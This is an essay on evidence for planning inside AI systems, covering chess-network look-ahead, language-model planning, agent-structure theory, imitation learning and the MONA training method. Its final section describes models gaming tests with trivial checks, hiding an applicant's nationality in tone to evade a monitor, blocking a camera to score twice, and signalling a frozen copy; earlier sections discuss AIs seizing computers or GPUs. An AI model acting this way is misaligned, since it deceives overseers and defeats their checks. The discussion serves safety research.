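The best causal evidence of planning in a single forward pass comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes Leela's moves, with the program's outer search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

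The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count both players' moves, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice before either piece has moved.

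To test this, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations of one square, in one layer, from the altered run into the original run and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. In the tenth layer, copying the activations of the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the first move's square, the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

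The team also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a transformer, often carries this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Removing that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links all at once had a much smaller effect.

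Other heads follow how particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the team stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's destination. Such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network seems to work out what the piece could do after it arrives. A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

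This evidence concerns only one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines. They also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. He selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network's choice between the two moves depended partly on what each leads to. This is some evidence of search in the stricter sense, though only between two options and over three moves.

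He also tested moves further ahead. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. There were weak signs that the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move, did too, and this seems to be near the limit. The effect depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved, and was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else. The same pattern had a similar effect when it came two or four moves later, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism for different points in the future.

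Cruz concedes that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap, since a mechanism that recognises a kind of exchange and passes its result back to the present move is matching a pattern but could also be part of a planner. Neither study gives a full account of the procedure, like the one for Sokoban, that would show how the parts fit together.

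A more serious complication is that the network solves thousands of puzzles partway through a pass and then gets them wrong, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They fed the activations from each layer into the part of the network that picks the move, to see what it would have played if the pass had ended there. Using the same filters as the earlier study, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

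The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The square of the third move still mattered, the same attention head still carried information back from that square, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers favour safe play, and the winning move is often a sacrifice. When the team weakened the network's response to threats from the opponent, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it failed some puzzles it had solved before.

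To test whether training had taught the network to prefer the safe moves in these positions, the team ran the search that generates Leela's training data. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the preference for safety is probably a habit that works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it doesn't.

Finding look-ahead inside a network doesn't show that it determines what the network does. Leela's network predicts consequences, but those predictions are one of several influences on its move, and habit can outweigh them. The look-ahead did not determine the move in any of the 8,648 positions.

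The chess results also complicate the contrast between amortised and direct optimisation. Leela's network learned from a tree search, as AlphaGo Zero's did, and now does a little look-ahead internally. For a general engineering network trained on the results of a search, a small internal search might likewise be the most compact way to reproduce some of those results. But chess rewards look-ahead unusually strongly, as Jenner and colleagues point out. The part of an engineering problem that resembles sizing a beam may not need any.

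The network's look-ahead serves the current game. A seven-move plan is short even for chess, and none of the three studies reports anything like a goal that extends beyond the game.

### Language models

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible reasons why a language model's activations might contain information about future words. In pre-caching, the model does work at the present word that is useful only later. With breadcrumbs, the features the model needs for the present word happen to be useful later too. A probe that detects information about future words can't distinguish the two.

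Wu and colleagues changed the training to separate computation a model does in order to help with later words from computation that just happens to help. In ordinary training, a model gets credit at each position for computation that helps with later words. Myopic training removes that credit. If the myopic model does much worse, the ordinary one must have been preparing on purpose, in the limited sense that training rewarded it for doing so.

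For small models such as GPT-2, released in 2019, the gap suggested little pre-caching, and most of the useful information about later words seemed to be breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to current systems, which are far larger. The test also measures only preparation in general. It doesn't show how many words ahead the preparation reaches or whether the model compares different continuations.

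In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it ended the line with "green".

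The plan's apparent goal was to finish the rhyme, and it reached only to the end of the line, about seven words away, but the interventions show that it shaped the words in between. The plan is hard to explain as breadcrumbs, since representing "rabbit" does little to help predict the first word of the new line. The model represented two candidate words at once, which is a limited form of considering options but doesn't show that it drafted a line for each and compared them.

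This planning also spanned several passes. One made the candidate words available, and later ones used them to build the line. A model that had to return a complete design in a single pass would have no later passes to do this in. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights, like theirs for Sokoban, applies to every input. We therefore can't infer from one couplet how often a model plans its rhymes, let alone its arguments.

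*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures more generally how far ahead a model plans. The method compresses the model's internal computation into a short code, then calculates how much information the code from before the first new word gives about the computation behind later words. If the model prepares only for the next word, this information should quickly disappear for words further ahead.

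How far ahead the plan extended depended on the task. When models generated text from a formal grammar, the shared information declined steadily with distance, and the plan covered mainly the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, the shared information stayed comparatively high for positions further ahead, both in models trained to predict one token at a time and in models trained to predict several. Finding a path is much easier when working backwards from the destination, so a model benefits from working out the later steps before it writes the first.

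Measuring shared information is more like probing a model than intervening on it, so it can't establish that the models used what they had stored. But the contrast between the tasks fits the other studies, where plans covered most of a Sokoban level, a few moves of a chess game or one line of verse. Plans seem to get longer when early choices depend on later ones. This dependence also varies among engineering problems, so an AI that solves them in a single forward pass might form long internal plans for some parts of a design and none for others. Even the long plans could end with the finished design.

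## What success on unfamiliar problems implies about the inside

Researchers can look for plans inside existing chess networks, but nobody yet has a general AI engineer that works in a single forward pass. Some theorists have therefore asked what a system must contain if it succeeds at certain tasks.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, put the general question in 2019: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture? By an agent-like architecture he meant something like a world model and a goal, with a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He was asking, in effect, whether consequentialist behaviour implies consequentialist structure. He left the terms loose, because he thought most of the work lay in finding definitions that make the answer yes without making it trivial. (Anyone can define agent-like behaviour as whatever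 only an agent-like architecture produces, but that tells us nothing.)

### Lookup tables

The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists a good agent's next action for every sequence of observations. A program that looks up each action in the table behaves just like the agent but has no internal world model or goal.

Garrabrant didn't think this refuted the idea. Perhaps the only way to fill in such a table is to run an agent and record what it does. He therefore widened the claim, so that the agent-like architecture could be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention. When asked about the Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way, he said he wanted his definition to be general enough to count evolution as the agent-like process behind the wasp. A comment on *Clarifying the agent-like structure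 problem*, John Wentworth's 2022 version of the question, makes a similar point about a virus. The virus steers a whole population towards coughing without being a consequentialist, but one might say a consequentialist must have built it.

The wider claim is easier to defend but much less useful here, because training is a search. An AI that solves engineering problems in a single forward pass would therefore fit the claim no matter what it computed during that pass.

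Alex Altair tries to make the narrower claim precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. Altair considers running every policy in a large class for *T* steps in each of a large class of environments, discarding those that score badly, and asking what the rest have in common. The environments have to be varied because if they were all mazes without loops, "keep to the left-hand wall" would always succeed, and nobody would call that rule an agent.

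A lookup table would pass this filter, so Altair suggests two ways to exclude it. One is to limit the length of a policy's description, which a table soon exceeds as *T* grows. Altair sets the limit no lower than the length of a real agent, because a ten-line program can't do much. The other is to add environments, since any finite table lacks rows for some of them, while an agent might cope with the new ones.

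Altair then wants a guarantee of the form

*A*(π) ≥ *m*(*L*, *T*, ε)

where *A*(π) is how agent-like the structure of policy π is, *L* is the limit on its length, and ε is how far its performance falls short of ideal. Given a network's size, how long it ran and how well it did, *m* would be the least amount of agent structure it could have. Nobody has defined *A*, so this isn't yet a conjecture, let alone a theorem. *Agent structure problem*, a summary by the same team, calls the idea "pre-formal". Altair also allows that there may be policies which perform perfectly in the limit and have no agent structure at all, and would find a proof of that just as exciting.

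Memory limits rule out storing every answer, and *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* relies on them to dismiss tables in practice. But I think these limits leave room for systems other than planners, because a planner is only one way to compress a table. The network that chose between two routes with two multiplications was another, and it was probably shorter than any planner with a map. To conclude that a system is a planner because it isn't a table, someone has to show that no short rule like that network's exists for the tasks in question.

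### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this question by proving that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*<sub>*ss*′</sub>(*a*). These probabilities never change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent can see the whole state. They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

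The agent's goal is either a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

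For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with

|*P̂*<sub>*ss*′</sub>(*a*) − *P*<sub>*ss*′</sub>(*a*)| ≤ √( 2*P*<sub>*ss*′</sub>(*a*)(1 − *P*<sub>*ss*′</sub>(*a*)) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when the goal depth *n* is 51 and 0.033 when *n* is 501. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501, the probability can still be estimated from it to within 0.1.

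In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of jamming each time its button is pressed. A robot knows this, and the observer wants to learn it from the robot. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals, getting at most *r* jams in ten presses or getting more than *r*. Each goal starts with a different first move, so the robot's first move shows which one it picked. When *r* is 2, the chance of at most two jams is 38%, so a perfect robot picks more than two. When *r* is 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it picks at most three. From this switch, the observer concludes that the machine jams about three times in ten.

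More presses give a finer estimate. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound. Each press counts as two subgoals, because the robot has to get to the machine and press, and then the right outcome has to follow. The first move adds one more, so *N* presses make a goal of depth 2*N* + 1. Substituting this depth into the bound and setting δ to zero gives √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*), the usual standard error of a frequency measured over *N* trials. Questioning a perfect robot is therefore about as informative as pressing the button *N* times oneself.

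The agent needn't know much about rare events, even though rare failures matter a great deal in engineering. For a failure that happens once in a thousand uses, with *n* = 501 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.0021, more than twice the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent that breaks their assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

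Later papers weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. That limit makes sense because an agent that chose between the two bets by coin toss would get at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the machine. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state but can start over.

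### Agents with immediate goals

The theorem applies only to goals with more than one step. In a second theorem in the same paper, Richens and colleagues consider myopic agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. They show that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from a perfect myopic agent's choices. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Given two buttons, it would press the same one whether they worked 90% and 20% of the time or 50% and 40%.

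Whether the main theorem requires a single-pass engineer to have a world model depends on how people use the system. The theorem holds for any architecture, so a robot that achieves long sequences of goals must encode a world model in its policy, even if it runs only one forward pass per action. An engineer that returns one design and stops is closer to the myopic agent, and the theorem doesn't require it to have learned a world model.

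A system's designs can reveal what it knows. If a network correctly gives the thinnest steel beam that will hold one tonne, then two, then three, its answers show how a beam's strength depends on its thickness. A network probably couldn't do this across all of engineering without encoding a great deal of physics. But it could know how a finished beam will behave without being able to predict a long chain of events.

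### What a world model leaves open

A lookup table that lists the right move for every history and every goal would also satisfy the main theorem. The observer could offer it the same bets and recover the same probabilities, although the table never predicts anything. When Richens and colleagues write that agents "contain" world models, they mean that the policy holds enough information to reconstruct one. They say explicitly that the theorem doesn't prove the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. The Sokoban and chess experiments are better evidence that agents use their models.

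The theorem also applies to agents with no goals of their own. Someone else supplies each goal, and δ measures only how well the agent achieves it. An agent could meet the condition and still do nothing when nobody gave it a goal.

Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model contains enough information, at least in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined objective in the environment where the agent learned to succeed. Within that limit, this supports Yudkowsky's claim that the patterns behind success at one task also work for other outcomes.

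### The argument from new obstacles

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, give another argument from success to consequentialism. They consider an AI that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, since nobody knows the steps. The AI will also meet varied obstacles that nobody predicted. For instance, someone building a fusion rocket may find that the steel is bad and have to renegotiate with the supplier or look for a new one.

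The AI can't have memorised a strategy for every obstacle, because there could be arbitrarily many. Barnett and Gillen conclude that it must be able to work out strategies when obstacles appear. They also argue that working out every strategy in advance would take far more computing power than having one procedure that works them out on demand. If a new class of obstacle appeared, the stored strategies would be no help, while a system that stores its target outcome could try to find a new way to reach it.

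They define a consequentialist goal with mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another:

MI(early actions; success | later state) ≤ ε

with ε close to zero. Once we know the later state of the world, learning how the AI got there tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. If the patient is free of cancer and otherwise healthy, the goal is met whichever drug did it. A rule such as "always act kindly" is the reverse, because whether the AI kept it depends on what it did along the way.

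Barnett and Gillen accept that the AI may have constraints on how it pursues its outcomes, and that its consequentialism will be approximate. But they think simple constraints are easy to get around. For example, an AI that is forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell.

I find the premise about varied obstacles convincing, but I am less convinced that it implies on-the-spot planning. The argument contrasts stored strategies with computed ones, but a trained network can also store a rule that covers cases absent from its training, as the two-route network did for closed routes and new lengths. Such a rule computes an answer on the spot without evaluating alternatives. Barnett and Gillen could reply that this works only for familiar kinds of obstacles, and that hard science keeps producing unfamiliar kinds. That seems right, but it makes the argument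 an empirical claim about how many kinds there are and how far learned rules generalize.

The argument also fits the single-pass engineer badly. Barnett and Gillen's AI works for years, learns facts and skills that nobody had when its training ended, and uses early discoveries to make later ones. They expect this to take a lot of serial work. A network that returns a design and stops can't discover that the steel is bad. It would need that information in advance, or its design would have to work anyway. So if Barnett and Gillen are right about hard science, their argument suggests that a single pass can't do it, rather than that a single pass would have to contain a planner.

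### A fixed goal or a goal for each context

Gillen defended a similar position against Matt MacDermott, another alignment researcher, in *Context-dependent consequentialism*. Gillen had claimed that a highly capable AI would be goal-directed. MacDermott replied that this could mean either that the AI works towards one fixed goal in every context, or that it is able to work towards goals, with the context determining which one it pursues, if any. He thought high capability implied only the second, and that an AI with a fixed goal was much more obviously dangerous. Gillen thought context-dependent goals would be unstable once the system reflected on them.

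Their main example was an AI that carries out a six-month machine-learning project. MacDermott granted that it would need some goal-directedness, since it must break an objective into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. But it might use only the resources it had been given. It could be able to hack into a server to get more graphics processors (GPUs) but see no reason to.

Gillen first took this to mean a planner with a list of forbidden strategies. He thought such a system could exist and be stable, but training the right prohibitions into it would be about as hard as training in the right goal. MacDermott meant a messier AI that learns human-like tactics from human data and combines them in new ways. If nobody in the data commandeers GPUs, the AI might never generate a plan to do so. Gillen then proposed the spectrum from memorised plans to planning on the spot, and MacDermott accepted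 it as a description of their disagreement.

MacDermott then argued that an AI can have broad knowledge and narrow consequentialism. It might understand well how to take over a server without using that knowledge in its planning. Gillen liked the distinction but thought it would fade as systems became more general. Research constantly requires noticing that some piece of knowledge is missing, getting it and using it in the plan. It would be strange if an AI that had learned to do this in thousands of situations couldn't do it with knowledge already in its memory.

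MacDermott argued that an AI becomes more capable by amortising more kinds of useful computation. One system may therefore outperform another without doing more internal search, because its learned habits combine more effectively. He compared two chess programs that search the same tree, one with excellent learned evaluations and one with crude hand-written ones. The first plays much better. Gillen answered that language models seemed to lack what he called robust planning, meaning planning that still works when entirely new obstacles appear. In his view, any algorithm that could do this was consequentialist, so MacDermott's distinction between consequentialist behaviour and consequentialist algorithms wasn't a crux for him.

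That definition makes Gillen's claim easier to defend but less informative about structure. If every algorithm that overcomes new obstacles counts as consequentialist, whatever its steps, then success implies a consequentialist algorithm but doesn't tell us whether that algorithm uses search. Gillen cared less about that question than about what else the system would do.

His best argument was that in any truly novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that differ more from the AI's training data than acquiring GPUs does. An AI that could manage those parts should also be able to realise that it needs more computing power, look for ways to get it, try several, and backtrack when one fails. MacDermott said he could not refute this. Both agreed that "different" needed a better definition, since what matters is which cases count as different for the training algorithm.

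### What training makes accessible

After a week's break, Gillen strengthened the claim. He thought that with enough varied training, almost any learner would pick up patterns general enough to cover the GPU case. MacDermott objected that this depends heavily on how the learner stores what it knows. His example was the reversal curse, a weakness of language models. A model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, even though both answers follow from the same fact. That model could much more easily trick Cruise into thinking it knew his mother than trick her into thinking it knew her son.

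Gillen agreed that some knowledge is harder to reach. But he thought the procedure for searching for it would always be available, because it consists of general habits such as thinking of related things or considering where the answer might be written down.

I think MacDermott's point is stronger for a network that answers in one pass. The habits Gillen describes involve trying again after a first attempt fails, and a single pass has very little room for that. The models that couldn't combine two newly learned facts without writing out the intermediate step had a similar difficulty.

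MacDermott then offered three thought experiments to show that a competent consequentialist can also have habits which don't serve its goal.

- **The word "blah".** Train an AI to act as a capable agent, except that it must output only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". MacDermott doubted that it would search for ways to say "blah". He was more than 80% confident that it would usually learn a simple rule that bypasses the planning.
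- **The letter g.** Train it never to use that letter in its chain of thought. MacDermott expected it to find synonyms, but also to become a little less likely to use methods with names like "graph aggregation".
- **A research style.** Reward it for ideas in the style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. It might then ignore some effective strategies, because they no longer occurred to it.

Gillen at first thought the AI in the "blah" case might follow a simple rule, or might be an agent that finds "blah" beautiful or fears punishment for leaving it out. He considered both possible because all the AI's outputs come from the same weights. He eventually said MacDermott had persuaded him to change his mind about the single-word case. He also accepted that the missing letter would probably shift the AI's choices on problems with many solutions, but not on problems with only one, where training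 would penalize failure.

Gillen expected the overall push to solve the problem to eventually override most such habits. For example, an AI with a Schmidhuber-like style might notice after six months that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and set out to correct this. MacDermott expected many of the habits to generalise robustly. Gillen considered reflection the biggest obstacle to MacDermott's view, but the dialogue ended before they had properly discussed it.

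In the discussion underneath, one participant hoped for an AI that is consequentialist enough to be useful but doesn't examine its own values, like an accountant who worked for the Nazis for 40 years and thought only about accounting. Another doubted that this combination is possible, because hard problems sometimes force people to reconsider their whole strategy. The reply was that an AI could reconsider its strategy without ever reconsidering its values.

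### Planning problems in disguise

Language models often failed easy variants of famous riddles by giving the answer to the famous version, which Gillen cited as part of the evidence that they lacked robust planning. Planning researchers run a more systematic test of the same kind by changing the words of a standard problem.

Researchers usually disguise Blocks World, a block-stacking task. The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but renames the actions and relations. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of new names. In one, the four actions are "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and in another they are nonsense strings such as "tltezi". Having many sets is useful because a model could have seen any one published set during training. Some researchers use neutral names and others use deliberately misleading ones. *Enhancing LLM Planning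 Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) mixes the two to test whether models rely on common sense about the words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) changes "stack" to "act3" without mentioning the renaming, so a model has to work out how the world behaves from the rules alone.

Changing the names doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules, but it made a large difference to how well some models did. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did very well on ordinary block problems and "extremely poorly" in a domain called Mystery.

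Stronger models have done much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best conventional planners on standard tasks, including the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA, a well-known conventional planner. Scores fell consistently when the names in the tasks carried no meaning, so the models got some help from the words. But the best models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept much of their ability.

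*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four sets of problems, two plain and two disguised. It mainly studies a system that uses a formal planning language to help models, but it also reports scores for models without that help.

| Model, without help | Average over the four sets | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 14.9 points |
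| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 23.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 97% | 1 point |

Gemini 3 Flash, in the last row, must have solved roughly 95% or more of the disguised problems, because with four sets and a standard deviation of one point, no set can be far from the mean. The other two models' larger spreads mean that some sets were much harder for them, but we can't tell from the spreads whether those were the disguised ones. The improvement is also uneven. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four sets with help, but did much worse without it.

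Long reasoning probably accounts for a good part of the improvement, because Blocks World problems can become too large to solve in a single pass. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* associates the new ability with reasoning models but leaves the reason for it open. Long reasoning clearly isn't enough by itself, since DeepSeek-R1 does it too. We would learn the most about a single-pass engineer by giving one model the disguised problems twice, with and without written reasoning. Even without written reasoning, a model that lists 20 actions uses at least 20 passes.

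Gillen and MacDermott could each claim some support from these results. The drop in scores fits MacDermott's view that what a model can do depends on surface features of the context, as with the reversal curse. Gillen could point out that the best models now solve most of the problems, which suggests they have learned patterns general enough to apply even when the names are new to them.

However, renaming the parts of a problem doesn't change how to solve it. Any Blocks World problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. A model that recognizes Blocks World despite the new names can follow this recipe without searching. Success on the harder competition problems is better evidence of planning, because conventional planners need a great deal of search to solve them. A closer test of Gillen's claim would change the rules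 partway through a task, so that the model had to detect that its plan no longer worked and find another. All these problems also limit the model to a fixed list of actions, so none of them could show whether it would seek computing power it hadn't been offered.

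## How training sets the length of the horizon

An AI that knows how to get more computing power still needs a reason to pursue it. That reason has to come from training and depends very little on how the network computes its answers. The robot with the table of Q-values acts for a reward several steps away without looking ahead. Leela's chess network does look ahead, but only to outcomes within the current game.

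In reinforcement learning, the horizon is part of the quantity that training tries to raise, the discounted return. For an action at step *i*, this is

*G*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>*i*+2</sub> + … + γ<sup>*T*−*i*</sup>*r*<sub>*T*</sub>

where *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is the reward at step *j*, γ is the discount factor and *T* is the last step of the episode. An episode is one complete run, such as a game, after which everything starts afresh. The discount factor makes later rewards fade. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value, and one a hundred steps away keeps almost nothing. At 0.99, they keep 90% and 37%. The end of the episode is a hard limit, because a reward after step *T* doesn't enter the sum at all.

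Suppose a single-pass network designs footbridges for a city and earns points for each job. It can propose a sound bridge, which earns 10 points, or a bridge with bearings that wear out, which earns 8. The second bridge also brings in one repair job a year for the next five years, each worth 1 point.

| Training set-up, one step per year | Sound bridge | Bridge that needs repairs |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 10 | 8 |
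| γ = 0.5, episode covers all five repairs | 10 | 8.97 |
| γ = 0.9, episode ends after two repairs | 10 | 9.71 |
| γ = 0.9, episode covers all five repairs | 10 | 11.69 |

Only the last set-up teaches the network to choose bad bearings. It would still choose them in a single pass, and it wouldn't have to represent the repairs, because training would just have made such bridges more likely.

If each episode consists of one design, there are no later steps to discount, but the horizon can still be long. The grader could wait five years and include the repair income in the grade, in which case the bridge with bad bearings would score 13. So the horizon also depends on what the reward measures. A grade based on a bridge's stiffness and cost is about the design itself, while a grade based on the city's later spending rewards the network for whatever makes the city spend.

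### Imitating people

Imitation learning gives a network credit for producing what an engineer would have produced, regardless of what the design leads to, so the network learns its horizon from the people it imitates. If the engineers in its training data sometimes chose poor bearings to win repair work, the network would learn to do so about as often as they did.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that this keeps even very advanced imitators from taking total control over humanity and allowing human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would allow extinction if they had it. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, they point out, and training pushes an imitator to be a good one.

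Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some component inside the imitator taking over its behaviour. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that predicting well requires deciding what to think about, and that a component making those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately and could do so better if it first seized the world's computers. They reply that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. The component has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation, so the simplest model of their effects ends when the computation does. It may model the Earth in detail, because it has to predict people, without modelling how its own choices change the Earth.

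They give a similar answer to the argument, adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, that an inner agent might imitate people during training and pursue its own aims afterwards. Such an agent would need to believe in a world that continues after the next training update, and its job doesn't require that belief. They also argue that training would gradually remove the agent. Its only useful act during training is to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and a constant "yes" would work just as well. They concede that this second point isn't decisive, since it depends on the network's design and is harder to defend if different parts share weights.

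Yudkowsky also objects that anything able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must contain means-end reasoning. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but they say such a routine needs a goal and a list of possible actions as input, and outputs only a plan. Something else would have to carry the plan out. The simulated reasoning is also human reasoning, which they describe as a bit lazy and fairly good.

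The researcher David Krueger suggested that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first. The reply is that no person has ever acted optimally, if that includes taking over the world as a precaution, and the difference is easy to detect in the data. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that takes itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligence. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author couldn't write a plan for world conquest that works. Finally, Christiano thought a predictor might come to suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data to manipulate it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same explanation without the beings is simpler.

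The case seems strong for an AI that resembles people. But several of the replies rely on what people can't do, and the single-pass engineer is supposed to solve problems that no human engineer has solved. As with Millidge's textbook from 2100, what makes the imitator safe may also keep it from designing the new machine. Cohen and Hutter also argue only about extinction, and an imitator of people could still have goals that span a human career.

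### Rewarding each step alone

Developers who want a model to do more than imitate can still use reinforcement learning, but with a shorter horizon. Myopic training sets the discount factor γ to zero, so each action is credited only with its immediate reward. On its own, this fails for any task in which early steps lead to reward only later, because those steps would get no credit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the missing foresight into the reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the work comes from a team at Google DeepMind that includes Rohin Shah. Their policy picks

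π(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> [*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*)]

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward for action *a* and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can therefore learn to take a step that pays off much later, but only if the overseer can see why it would.

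The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. The team built three small environments where this can happen.

In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests covers whether they are correct, but not whether they are thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivially easy tests that bad code could pass. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. (The team had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for learning.)

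In the second, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

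The third environment is a grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Agents learn this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA.

In the two language-model environments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence training on the first. This is good evidence that the training horizon produced the cheating, rather than the network or the quality of supervision. The grid results support this too, because the agent became more likely to block the camera as the team lengthened the horizon. When the team made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some intermediate horizon it still performed well without cheating.

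MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used that copy's success as the approval for the rewritten application. The model soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its text. They conclude that the overseer should judge whether a step seems good without waiting to see how it turns out.

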